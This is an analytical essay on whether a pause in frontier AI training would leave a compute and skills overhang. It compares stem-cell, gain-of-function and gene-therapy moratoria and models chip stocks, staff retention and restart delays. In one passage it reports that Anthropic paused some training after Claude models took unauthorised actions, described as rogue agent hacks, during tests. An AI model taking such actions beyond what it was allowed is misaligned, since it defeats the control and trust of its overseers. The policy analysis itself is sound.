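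The decline began surprisingly early. Research takes six months to a year to reach print, so many of the papers missing in 2001 would have come from work planned before Bush's August announcement. Furman and colleagues suggest that the disputed 2000 election and the hold on grants had already discouraged researchers. If they are right, waiting for the rule did almost as much harm as the rule itself. The early fall could also mean that RNA interference is an imperfect comparison.

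*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015), however, found no significant effect on total American output. American scientists contributed to 34% of the 1,847 papers it identified on human embryonic stem cells published between 1999 and 2010. That was the same as their share of papers on RNA interference and slightly more than their 29% share of other stem-cell research.

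The two results conflict less than they seem to. Most of the 1,847 papers appeared after 2003, when American research was recovering, so a share calculated over the whole period hides an early dip. The studies also count different papers. Vakili and colleagues found only 42 papers on these cells in the first five years after Thomson's discovery. The 16 papers that Furman and colleagues followed received about 500 citations a year on average, so many of the citing papers were probably reviews or work in neighbouring areas. Both studies fit an early dip followed by a recovery, but the size of the dip is uncertain.

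### Did the stem-cell money disappear or move?

Much of the money came from new sources. Harvard set up a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Furman and colleagues estimate that private funding roughly matched public funding in the years after 2001. A contributor to *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune*, in The Scientist, argued that Bush's policy had increased total funding by prompting states, companies and charities to invest. That is plausible, but some of them might have invested in such a promising field anyway.

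State money came too late to start the recovery. In December 2005, New Jersey became the first state to award research grants, but American output had been recovering for more than a year by then. Vakili and colleagues report that states provided $250 million in 2007. From about that year, the number of papers rose sharply in the five states that funded the work first and fell in states that never funded it. California accounted for 30% of American papers.

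Replacing federal money took effort as well as donors. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute in California said in The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* that he was "limiting my effort in this field" because raising private money and equipping a separate laboratory took resources away from other work. Universities with rich donors could afford this more easily, which probably explains much of the gap between the leading universities and the rest.

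Scientists also worked with foreign partners. Almost 30% of American papers on these cells had a co-author abroad, most often in a country with permissive rules. International collaborations fell in 2001 but did no worse than expected afterwards, while work by purely American teams declined.

Countries that restricted the research itself did much worse than the United States. The ten countries that Vakili and colleagues put in this group, including Germany, France, Italy and Japan, together produced 11% of the papers on human embryonic stem cells, compared with 28% of papers on other stem cells and 25% on RNA interference. The classification of countries also took public attitudes into account, so these may explain some of the difference. A broad pause on AI training would be more like these countries' rules than like Bush's, because developers could not get around it by finding another funder.

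Researchers could still look for a substitute for embryonic stem cells. In 2006 Kazutoshi Takahashi and Shinya Yamanaka, working in Japan, reprogrammed ordinary mouse cells to behave much like them, and scientists did the same with human cells a year later. The method let many laboratories work without embryos.

### Did stem-cell scientists leave the country?

Many American stem-cell scientists had the chance to leave the country, but few seem to have done so. In a 2006 survey by Aaron Levine, then at Princeton, heads of American stem-cell laboratories were 5.3 times as likely as other biomedical laboratory heads to have received a job offer from abroad in the previous year (California Stem Cell Report, *Hard Data*, 2006). About 12% had offers both from abroad and at home. However, offers partly reflect how fashionable a field is, and the survey did not record whether people accepted them.

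Verginer and Riccaboni (2021), in *Stem cell legislation and its impact on the geographic preferences*, tracked scientists' actual moves from 1998 to 2008 using the addresses on their papers. Among researchers who moved to another city, those working on human embryonic stem cells became more likely to go abroad in 2003, but the rise was not statistically significant and soon reversed. The group was small, so the study could have missed a modest outflow.

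Researchers' moves within the United States changed more clearly. In November 2004 Californians approved Proposition 71, which promised $3 billion for stem-cell research over ten years. The share of moving researchers who chose California rose from 5% in 2003 to 12% in 2006, then returned to the usual 7%. Lawsuits delayed the research money until 2006, so some scientists moved because of the promised money before it was available.

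Uncertainty about future rules could also lead scientists to leave. Levine (2006), in *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research*, reports that Roger Pedersen, a leading stem-cell scientist in San Francisco, decided to move to Britain before Bush announced his policy because he did not know what the government would allow.

### Pauses in research on more dangerous viruses

Gain-of-function experiments give an organism new abilities, and the controversial ones could make a virus deadlier or easier to spread. Scientists usually justify them as a way to learn which mutations to watch for, while critics fear an altered virus could escape from a laboratory.

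Two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, changed the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In January 2012 leading flu researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days while governments and scientists discussed the risks. But the halt lasted a year, according to Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*. Researchers with American funding had to wait a little longer for new rules.

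In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to spread through the air between mammals, according to HHS, the federal health department. NIH wrote to the leaders of 18 projects and decided case by case which experiments had to stop. NIH director Francis Collins later put the total at 21 projects and said exceptions had allowed ten to continue, five on influenza and five on MERS. The MERS exceptions mattered because the virus was then killing people in the Middle East, and scientists needed infected animals to test treatments.

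BioCentury's *U.S. calls pathogen research timeout* (2014) reported that the government expected to finish its review in 2015, but NIH (2017) did not lift the pause until 19 December 2017. Proposals for the riskiest experiments then had to pass a new federal review. Fouchier and Kawaoka's approval to resume became public only in early 2019, more than four years after the pause began. In the meantime, both kept their laboratories open and did other flu research.

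President Trump's executive order of May 2025 suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the United States until officials wrote a new policy, and banned federal funding for such research in China and other "countries of concern". Officials had 120 days to write the policy but released it on 28 July 2026, almost 15 months after the order.

The new policy is much broader than the 2014 pause. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), it bans federal funding for seven kinds of research on any biological agent, whereas the pause covered only three groups of viruses, and it requires outside review of borderline projects. An institution that breaks the rules can lose eligibility for federal life-science grants for up to five years. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous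 GOF research* (2026), Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long opposed such experiments, welcomed both the ban and the flexible review of unclear cases.

Other scientists worry that nobody can tell in advance what the policy forbids. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who favours tighter control, thinks it could be too loose or too strict, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026). The same article reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 will stay suspended, and that about half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. A vague rule can therefore stop research it was not aimed at. Researchers may also avoid neighbouring topics to be safe, but no study has measured whether they do.

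### Stated end dates and actual ones

| Halt | Expected length | Actual length |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Until a conference early in 1975 | 7 months |
| H5N1 bird flu, 2012 | 60 days | 1 year |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014 | Until some time in 2015 | 3 years 2 months |
| Gain-of-function order, 2025 | 120 days to write a new policy | Almost 15 months, and 40 projects remain suspended |
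| Stem-cell funding, 2001 | No end date | 7 years 7 months |

Only the recombinant DNA moratorium ended roughly on time. Its organisers had already planned the meeting that would decide what came next, and the scientists who had called the halt could also end it. The other halts with an expected end lasted about two and a half to six times as long as planned, because officials or researchers had to agree on new rules first. An AI developer deciding whether to keep a training team together might therefore reasonably expect a "six-month" pause to last well over a year.

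The short halts apparently left their fields intact. Recombinant DNA research grew rapidly afterwards, and the leading bird flu groups returned to their work even after the much longer delay after 2014. But these pauses covered a small part of each laboratory's work. A virologist could study how flu spreads in nature while waiting, whereas a broad AI pause would stop most of a frontier training team's work.

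### Gene therapy after Jesse Gelsinger's death

Gene therapy treats disease by adding or changing genes, often with a modified virus that carries the new gene into cells. Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with an inherited disorder that stops the body from clearing ammonia, joined a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The virus set off a massive immune reaction, and he died on 17 September 1999, days after receiving the treatment.

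The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found serious failings at the university, stopped its gene-therapy trials and barred James Wilson, the scientist in charge, from human trials for at least five years, according to Scientific American. Researchers elsewhere could continue. The FDA and NIH told them to monitor trials more closely and set up regular meetings on safety, according to PharmaVoice (2015).

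Public and private funding dried up anyway, and gene therapy stalled for about a decade, according to Live Science's *A tragic gene therapy death that stalled the field for a decade*. Richard Jude Samulski, a gene therapy pioneer, told people in the mid-2000s that he worked on "biological nanoparticles", according to Science News' *How gene therapy overcame high-profile failures*. AI researchers had disguised their work in a similar way during the AI winters.

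Gelsinger's death was one of several causes. From 2002, several boys who had received gene therapy for an inherited immune deficiency developed leukaemia, and in January 2003 the FDA temporarily halted about 30 trials that used a similar kind of virus. The early treatments had also cured very few people, so investors might have lost patience even without the death.

"Stalled" also exaggerates how much research stopped. The Journal of Gene Medicine's international register lists roughly 100 new trials a year through most of the 2000s, about as many as in 1999. Most were small, early trials, which universities and hospitals can run fairly cheaply. The money that ran short was mainly the much larger sums companies need to turn a promising result into an approved treatment.

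Some of the researchers who stayed used the time well. Wilson, unable to run trials, went back to basic science and looked for safer viruses. His laboratory found AAV9, which is now used in Zolgensma, a treatment the FDA approved in 2019 for a fatal muscle-wasting disease in babies.

Investors returned only when treatments began to work. The European Union approved its first gene therapy in 2012, and by 2014 venture capitalists were investing again and companies were competing for experienced scientists, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Gene therapy hot again as success stories roll in* (2014). PLOS's *Gene Therapy Update* (2019) dates the first FDA approval to the end of 2017, 18 years after Gelsinger's death. New drugs normally take about ten years to develop, so lost confidence explains only part of those 18 years.

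### A rule compared with a loss of confidence

When Bush restricted federal funding for stem cell research, donors, companies and states that still believed in the field could replace the money. Gene therapy had no similar alternative because the same bad news discouraged all its funders at once. Officials can also lift a rule when they choose, but nobody can order investors to be confident again. Gene therapy investors waited for results, and the shortage of money delayed those results.

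An AI pause could delay investment or drive it away, depending on why governments imposed it. If they stopped training as a precaution while AI companies were doing well, investors would have reason to expect profits once training resumed, and many would wait. If they stopped it after an AI system had caused a disaster, customers and investors might leave, and lifting the ban would not bring them back immediately. Lenders who financed AI chips would probably be the least patient, because the chips lose value every year.

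### Did young scientists leave more often than senior ones?

Nobody seems to have measured how any of these moratoria affected scientists at different career stages. Verginer and Riccaboni included career stage in their analysis of scientists' moves, but only as a control. Furman and colleagues compared universities, not age groups. There are counts of the projects affected by the gain-of-function pauses, but apparently none of the students and staff who worked on them.

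Young scientists are probably more likely to leave. The 2014 pause lasted 38 months, most of the time it takes to finish a doctorate. A professor with several grants can wait that long by moving to permitted projects, but a student whose thesis depends on a forbidden experiment has to choose another subject. Younger scientists also move more easily. The economist Patrick Gaulé tracked nearly 2,000 foreign chemists at American universities and estimated that those who went home were seven times as likely to do so between 35 and 45 as after 50.

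The surviving accounts are a biased sample. Berg, Wilson and Samulski were established scientists who stayed and later succeeded, so their accounts may make waiting look easier than it was. Students who switched subjects or never entered the field do not appear in them.

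## What would today's AI researchers do during a pause?

When the US paused funding for gain-of-function research in 2014, virologists who lost a project could usually move to another one in the same laboratory. Most people who train frontier AI models could also change projects without changing employers, and for a year or so they would probably do that. Their employers would still have models to sell and protect, and many of them would lose valuable shares by leaving. Over several years they would have much less reason to stay. If they left, their teams would be harder to rebuild than if they had only changed projects.

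### How many people can run frontier training?

The number of people who train frontier models is probably in the low thousands worldwide, though nobody seems to have counted. OpenAI had 375 employees in February 2023, a month before it released GPT-4, according to The Information, and many of them did other jobs. Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3 names a little over 200 core contributors among more than 500 people. The report on DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the same year, lists about 200, including people who labelled data.

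If about ten American and Chinese companies each employ 200 to 500 people with direct experience of a large training run, the total is 2,000 to 5,000. Presumably only a small fraction of them could lead one. The estimate is rough because author lists are a poor guide to who has this experience. For example, Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 names more than 3,000 people.

Long experience is even scarcer. Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. At least four-fifths of those 5,300 had therefore worked there for less than two years.

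### What ties them to their employers

At the end of June, Anthropic's outstanding stock options were worth $98.2 billion more than it would cost to exercise them. Holders could already exercise about half of that value. The rest averages about $9 million for each of the 5,300 employees, who normally lose it if they leave. Anthropic also had $23.7 billion of expense still to record for restricted stock units, shares that employees receive as they meet conditions such as length of service. That is another $4.5 million per employee, to be recorded over an average of about two years. IBTimes UK warns that Anthropic's filing doesn't show how the equity is distributed, so a typical employee may have far less.

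A fall in the share price would weaken this tie but not break it. The options cost an average of $2.89 a share to exercise, and the shares closed at $106.45 on 30 November, according to the Associated Press. If the price fell by 80%, the average option would still be worth about $18. Share prices can also fall sharply without a pause. Anthropic's market value dropped from $2 trillion on its first day of trading to about $1.3 trillion by the end of the month, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

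The stock market listing also makes leaving easier. Eligible staff could sell up to 10% of their restricted holdings from the first day of trading and another 35% after the 2026 annual results. Employees who joined early have probably received most of their shares already, so the people with the most experience training models would lose the least stock by leaving. Anthropic's Class E shares for staff add no financial reason to stay, because they carry only limited votes and no economic rights, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

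The available retention figures are more than a year old. In 2025 SignalFire, a venture-capital firm that tracks careers through online profiles, reported two-year retention of 80% at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Those rates cover every kind of job and date from a time when rivals were bidding fiercely for researchers. Altman claimed that year that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. In a pause that covered every developer, such offers would probably stop, and more people might stay where they were.

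### What Anthropic did with its staff in 2026

Anthropic paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks after Claude models took unauthorised actions during tests (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). The pause covered the riskier reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated settings where a model practises tasks. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the start of September (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Product engineers build applications on top of models, so moving them left the training teams intact.

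The November transfer took people from the training teams. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to alignment and security "for the indefinite future", and was now moving more than 100 others. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) adds that they included some senior team leaders. If "dozens" means about 50, the two moves together involved about 3% of the company.

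Amodei's essay would let a good deal of training work continue. He writes in a footnote that smaller-scale research would go on and make up for "some (but far from all)" of the delay. Anthropic held back the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and limited the internal use of one model until it had done more tests. It waits 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research, much less than the 60 days or more that Amodei wants the law to require.

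Some of the safety work also keeps training skills in use. Mathur reports that Anthropic is improving its pretraining data and reinforcement-learning environments to make its models better aligned. Tech Trenches complains that the company decides for itself which work counts as safety under the 14-day rule. That is a fair criticism of the rule as a restraint, but the same discretion would help staff stay in practice. It is too early to know how many of the people who moved will go back to frontier work.

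### Where else they could go

This table gives rough judgements for a broad pause.

| Destination | Training skills it would keep in use | Likely appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Inference and products | Running large numbers of chips efficiently | High, since existing models would provide the income |
| Safety and security | Experiments on existing models | High, especially if the rules reserve compute for it |
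| Smaller models | Nearly all of them, at a smaller scale | High where the rules allow it |
| Robotics | Training, usually with much less data | Moderate |
| Science | Adapting models to biology or chemistry | Moderate |
| Finance | Training on private clusters | High pay but few jobs |
| Universities | Research ideas and teaching | Low pay and little compute |
| Countries outside the pause | All of them | Depends on pay, visas and the person's views |

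Researchers who moved into finance could keep more of their AI skills than one might expect. DeepSeek, for example, grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that had bought thousands of Nvidia chips for its own work. Scientific research would suit people who came to AI from science, such as Dario Amodei, who worked in biology first.

Some researchers would leave AI entirely. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September over the risks of AI and left the industry, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026). People who share his views might welcome a pause but not return after it. Researchers who chose their employer for its responsible practices might be more willing than most to wait out a pause. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits chose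 Anthropic because of such a practice, though he has an interest in saying so.

Labs not covered by the pause would gain from hiring the researchers it left without work. In 2025, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, recruited a senior Google researcher, Wu Yonghui, to lead its work on AI models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from them. They learn from blog posts, the outputs of American models, stolen secrets and conversations at San Francisco parties. An American pause would give them fewer new ideas to copy, so experienced American researchers would be more valuable to them.

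### How much of the skill is written down?

Code, settings and logs stay with the company when people leave, so a training team would have much better records than the people who made Fogbank did. A few companies have published such records. Meta released the logbook in which its engineers noted what broke and what they tried while training the model OPT-175B in 2021 and 2022. Hardware failures caused at least 35 manual restarts in two months. When training became unstable, the team went back to a saved copy of the model and continued training it in smaller steps.

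AI laboratories keep most of their research private. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in December, includes a curve of Anthropic's pretraining loss over time. OpenAI had published its own in November. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so it falls as models improve. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says laboratories rarely share such data. Outsiders can learn from the curve how fast Anthropic improved, but not how it did so. Anthropic also plans to move more of its research into restricted computing environments to protect its algorithms, so anyone who left would take only what they remembered.

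Researchers have turned part of the judgement into formulas. Kaplan notes that they can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's results from models trained with no more than a thousandth of its compute. If a pause capped only the largest runs, researchers could keep practising this kind of planning.

Other problems appear only on very large clusters. Llama 3's training on 16,384 chips was interrupted about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, training on 100,000 chips would be interrupted about every half hour. Meta's software handled nearly all of the Llama 3 interruptions, and staff had to intervene heavily only three times. Engineers can therefore automate responses to familiar faults, but new chips and networks bring unfamiliar ones. After a three-year pause, a team might have to learn the faults of two or three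 generations of hardware at once.

No study has measured how much of the skill of training frontier models is tacit. The share is probably smaller than in welding a reactor's steam pipes, because training happens on computers that record nearly every step. But logs may not record why an engineer distrusted a result or abandoned an experiment.

### AI systems as a store of skill

AI developers also have software that can do part of their work, which shipyards and weapons plants lacked. Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, and the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Amodei claims in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models write most of the code at major AI companies.

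Anthropic was selling shares when it gave those figures, and the amount of code is a poor measure of skill. METR estimated from internal data and staff interviews that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, and credited much of the increase to AI, according to the Associated Press. The two comparisons cover different periods, but 45 times as much code did not bring nearly 45 times the progress. Compute and human judgement, for example about which experiments to run, probably still determine much of the speed of progress.

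Within those limits, a model could preserve skill well. Its weights don't change while it is unused, so a model that could find faults in a training run before a pause could do the same three years later. It also remains available after researchers leave, and it can read years of code and logs much faster than a new recruit.

However, the model's knowledge of chips and software would date from the year it was trained, and the company could not train a replacement until the pause ended. The AI Futures Project's strict rule would also forbid companies to use their own models internally, so staff could not use Claude to keep their training software up to date. Engineers who leave most of the coding to Claude may already be losing practice. If so, a company that could not use its models would be worse off than one would expect from its headcount.

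### Changing projects or scattering

Anthropic could return transferred staff to frontier work within weeks, because they would still have the same employer, tools and colleagues. Someone who had left would have to want to return, agree on pay, leave another job and learn what had changed. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) considers "many years of slowdown" necessary. Over that long a period, most of today's share awards would pay out before training resumed, and people would have time to build careers elsewhere.

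Losing a few people can matter a lot when each does a different specialized job. Suppose a large run needs ten kinds of specialist, and each person who left has an independent 80% chance of coming back. With one person for each job, the chance of filling all ten is only 11%. With two for each job it is 66%, and with three it is 92%. A company could therefore reduce this risk cheaply by training deputies before a pause began.

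The calculation assumes that people decide separately, but AI researchers often move in groups. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. A group that moved together would keep its shared skill, but its old employer would lose nearly all of that skill at once.

Normal staff turnover is a poor guide to the effects of a pause. By 2025, only three of the 14 people who wrote Meta's first Llama paper in 2023 still worked there. Two of the others had co-founded the French company Mistral, which released its first model within months, and Meta trained larger Llama models with other staff. Both companies coped because they could keep training models. A broad pause would have stopped the people who left from using their skills and the people who stayed from passing theirs on.

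## How would capacity change over pauses of different lengths?

If governments halted all frontier research for three years, the world would probably end the pause with about twice as much compute as it had at the start, but only about a quarter of what it would have had otherwise. Training teams would need a year or more to get back into practice. A cap on only the largest training runs would barely change the number of chips. These estimates come from a simple model that combines chips, skill and restart times. Many of its numbers are guesses, so the differences between scenarios are more reliable than any single figure.

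### How far shipments would have to fall

Next year's stock of chips equals this year's stock, minus retired chips, plus new shipments. In the table, the stock starts at 100 chips, and owners retire 25% of it each year.

| Shipments a year | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Where the stock settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 175 | 231 | 273 | 400 |
| 40 | 115 | 126 | 135 | 160 |
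| 10 | 85 | 74 | 65 | 40 |

The stock stops changing when retirements equal shipments, so it settles at yearly shipments divided by the retirement rate. The stock shrinks only if shipments fall below 25 a year, which is a drop of more than three quarters if suppliers had been shipping 100 a year. A 60% drop would badly hurt chipmakers, but the stock would still grow by a third in three years.

For a mature product whose stock had already settled at 400, any fall in shipments would shrink that stock. The stock of AI chips is still far from settling, because suppliers sold most of them very recently.

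### Current stock and shipments

The research institute Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of 8-bit operations a chip can do each second divided by the number an H100 can do. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that suppliers had sold chips equal to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running, if installation takes three months. The true figures could be quite different. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the top of the range is about twice the bottom for most of its estimates.

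In the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents, 65.5% of the total for the companies in Voronoi's *Ranked*, so together they shipped about 4.5 million. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions have been doubling every nine months since 2024. If that continued through December 2026, suppliers shipped about 33 million that year, and the cumulative total sold reached about 53 million.

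Two newer figures support this estimate. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, a rate that would increase 20 million to 52 million. It also estimates shipments of Google's TPUs at 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. That is 22% of the 9 million that the doubling rate implies for the quarter, almost the same as Google's share at the end of 2025.

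The scenarios below set the 53 million at 100, so shipments in 2026 equal 62. The first table uses a retirement rate of 25% a year, which implies an average life of four years, within the likely range of three to six given in Epoch AI's *Methodology*. That rate is probably too high for the next few years, because about 62% of the chips date from 2026 and another 25% from 2025. If every chip lasted exactly five years, owners would retire only the other 13% during a pause from 2027 to 2029, or about 4% a year. They would then retire most of the rest in 2030 and 2031.

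The scenarios assume that 10% of chips fail each year, the top of the range estimated earlier from Meta's chip failures. At that rate, the stock shrinks only if annual shipments fall below 10, which is 84% below their 2026 level.

Better chips make the stock of compute even less likely to shrink. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year. If that continued, the same spending would buy 2.2 times as much compute in the third year of a pause as in 2026. Buyers would then have to cut spending by 93% before the stock began to shrink.

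### Assumptions for the two kinds of pause

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that five leading developers together had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 38% of the chips then running. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, while Anthropic's accounts for early 2026 show about two-thirds going to research. If all five fell between those shares, frontier research and training used about 19% to 26% of the world's accelerators. The share has probably risen since, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the industry as a whole, so the scenarios use 30%.

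Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

The scenarios use these assumptions:

- Without a pause, spending on chips grows by 50% a year for three years and then stays flat.
- With a cap on the largest runs, spending is 10% lower than that every year.
- With a halt to all frontier research, chips already on order keep arriving for six months at the rate of late 2026. Spending then falls to 40% of its 2026 level and stays there.

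Growth of 50% is slower than the recent trend, as hyperscalers have been raising capital expenditure by about 70% a year. But Epoch AI notes that their spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year and that rapid growth is not guaranteed after 2026.

The 40% estimate for a broad halt depends on how fast inference grows. Research would free 30 of the 100 chips, leaving 70 in other uses. If those uses grew by 75% in the first year, they would need about 122 chips. Owners would still have 90 after retirements, so they would buy 32, which would cost about 40% of what they spent in 2026. If other uses grew by only 50%, owners would spend less than 20% of the 2026 amount. If other uses doubled, owners would spend about 60%.

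### Results for six months, three years and ten years

The table gives all three measures of capacity. The multiple of the starting stock also shows how much larger the first training run after the pause could be than the last one before it, if both used the same share of the world's chips.

| Pause | Stock (million H100-equivalents) | Multiple of starting stock | Share of unpaused stock | Skill left | Restart lag |
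|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest runs only, 6 months | 80 | 1.5 | 96% | 97% | Weeks |
| Largest runs only, 3 years | 410 | 7.7 | 91% | 86% | A few months |
| Largest runs only, 10 years | 4,300 | 82 | 90% | 60% | About a year |
| All frontier research, 6 months | 74 | 1.4 | 89% | 87% | 1–3 months |
| All frontier research, 3 years | 113 | 2.1 | 25% | 45% | 1–2 years |
| All frontier research, 10 years | 600 | 11 | 12% | 7% | 3–6 years |

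A cap on the largest runs produces the overhang that critics of a pause fear. After three years, developers could train a model with almost eight times the compute of the last big run, nearly as much as they could have used without the cap. They would also have better algorithms, because smaller experiments would have continued. Progress would then be close to that in Stein-Perlman's model, where laboratories return to the trend from before the cap.

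A broad pause leaves a much smaller overhang. After three years, the stock reaches 213 with a pause and 843 without one, close to the 195 and 800 in the invented example at the start. Without a pause, the stock would have passed 213 after a year, so the supply of chips is about two years behind. After a ten-year broad pause, the stock is 11 times its starting size but more than six years behind.

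Developers might not get all these chips on the day a broad pause ended, because inference customers would be using many of them. The ten-year rows are also very rough, because they depend on chips continuing to get 30% more cost-effective every year for a decade, which may be impossible.

### Skill and the restart lag

For a broad pause, the skill column assumes that 10% of experienced staff leave each year, about the rate implied by Anthropic's two-year retention of 80%, and that those who stay lose 15% of their experience a year. Skill after *t* years is then (0.90 × 0.85)^*t*. This combined loss is slower than those measured in factories, because an AI company keeps its records and existing models. If AI teams forgot as fast as Lockheed's aircraft factory, they would have 23% of their skill left after three years instead of 45%.

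The assumed loss under a cap on the largest runs is only 5% a year, because teams would keep practising at a smaller scale and could train recruits to replace people who left.

The restart lag is the time training takes to return to its earlier scale. The inputs recover in parallel, so the slowest one sets the lag. After a three-year broad pause, existing sites would probably still be running inference, and developers might need a few months to gather chips and rebuild their networks. They would need fewer than half the available chips to match their last big run. Their teams would take longest to recover, because they would be out of practice and would have to learn the faults of new hardware.

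After a ten-year pause, developers would have to train many people from scratch, which takes about five years for a doctoral student. A developer that had given up its sites might also wait four or five years for a new grid connection. The lag could be shorter if companies could use their AI models to teach new staff, or if another country had kept its teams practicing.

### What the extra chips would do to research

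Doubling the number of chips would less than double the speed of research. For its model of when AI will automate its own development, the AI Futures Project estimates from interviews and surveys that ten times as much compute for experiments raises research effort about 2.5 times. One of the model's developers also estimated in an online discussion that 100 times as much human research labour would raise effort about three times.

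By this rule, research speed is proportional to compute raised to the power of log₁₀(2.5), or about 0.4. After a three-year broad pause, compute would be 2.1 times its starting level, so research would go about 35% faster than before the pause. Without a pause, compute would be 8.4 times its starting level and research about 130% faster. Developers returning from the pause would therefore have a quarter of the compute they would otherwise have had, but about 58% of the research speed.

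The loss of skill would cancel much of the gain. If a team with 45% of its skill works like a team 45% as large, the loss slows research by about 17%, leaving it only about 12% faster than before the pause. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because the quality of researchers matters more than their number. On these assumptions, progress after a three-year broad pause would resume at roughly its old rate.

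The same developer also ran the AI Futures Model with research continuing but compute for experiments and training frozen.

| | No freeze | Freeze from the start of 2027 | Freeze from the start of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI automates coding | 2030 | 2039 | March 2031 |
| Time from then to superintelligence | 1.3 years | Well over 5 years | 4 years |

The date of the freeze matters so much because a freeze stops new compute from arriving but leaves existing compute in use. In the model, compute for experiments is currently tripling every year, so a freeze in 2029 leaves researchers with several times as much as a freeze in 2027. They are also much closer to automating coding by 2029, so slower progress delays them less.

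In the model, growing compute provides about 70% of the growth in research effort, and a growing number of researchers provides the rest. If compute stops growing, research effort keeps growing at about 30% of its old pace, but software progress takes years to slow to that rate. The developer estimated that software progress would average about half its normal speed over roughly 12 years. Training runs would also stop getting larger, so overall AI progress would be about a quarter of its normal speed.

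These runs support RobertM's claim that a pause which holds back chips delays AI well beyond its end date. They do not test a pause directly, because training continues throughout. They also use one forecaster's settings and a simplified model of how compute and people combine. In the broad pause above, the stock still grows by about 29% a year, so progress afterwards would be faster than in the frozen runs.

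### Precedents in other technologies

In work published by AI Impacts, Heninger searched several hundred graphs for precedents in which something external, such as a war or a law, stopped a technology while its most important input kept improving. The graphs came from a database of 135 technologies, which mostly tracks costs and production, and from 21 case studies of sudden progress. If overhang was common, some of the graphs should show steady growth, then a pause, then a rapid return to the old trend.

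The closest match was the land speed record. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947, because the Second World War moved industry to other work, and it rose little until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers could hardly get one until the late 1950s. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, which then rose rapidly for two years without quite reaching the earlier trend, and stalled again. Heninger notes that few people spent much money on fast cars, and that a more important technology might have used jet engines sooner.

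Other near-matches had different causes. Progress in optical cables paused and then caught up, but it paused because the next generation needed three technical changes at once. Particle accelerators also progressed in bursts, when physicists invented new designs. The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933 while industrial methods improved, which might have allowed much cheaper production afterwards. Heninger could not find comparable prices, but Americans drank less after the ban than before it.

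A reader suggested warships as an example of overhang, because the 1922 Washington naval treaty restricted shipbuilding and the United States then built an enormous fleet in the Second World War. Heninger found signs of overhang in data on the US navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not in other large navies. He also found errors in the data and decided not to rely on the data. Wartime demand better explains the growth of the US fleet, since a country that suddenly needs ships will build them whether or not a treaty once limited its construction.

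Heninger argues that examples are lacking because bans tend to outlast their planned end, drive away investors and young researchers, and reduce demand for the input. These explanations resemble RobertM's argument and the history of the biomedical moratoria. Heninger adds that even supporters of nuclear power do not expect overhang. They hope looser rules would make reactors about ten times cheaper, whereas extending the 1960s cost trend to today would make them a million times cheaper.

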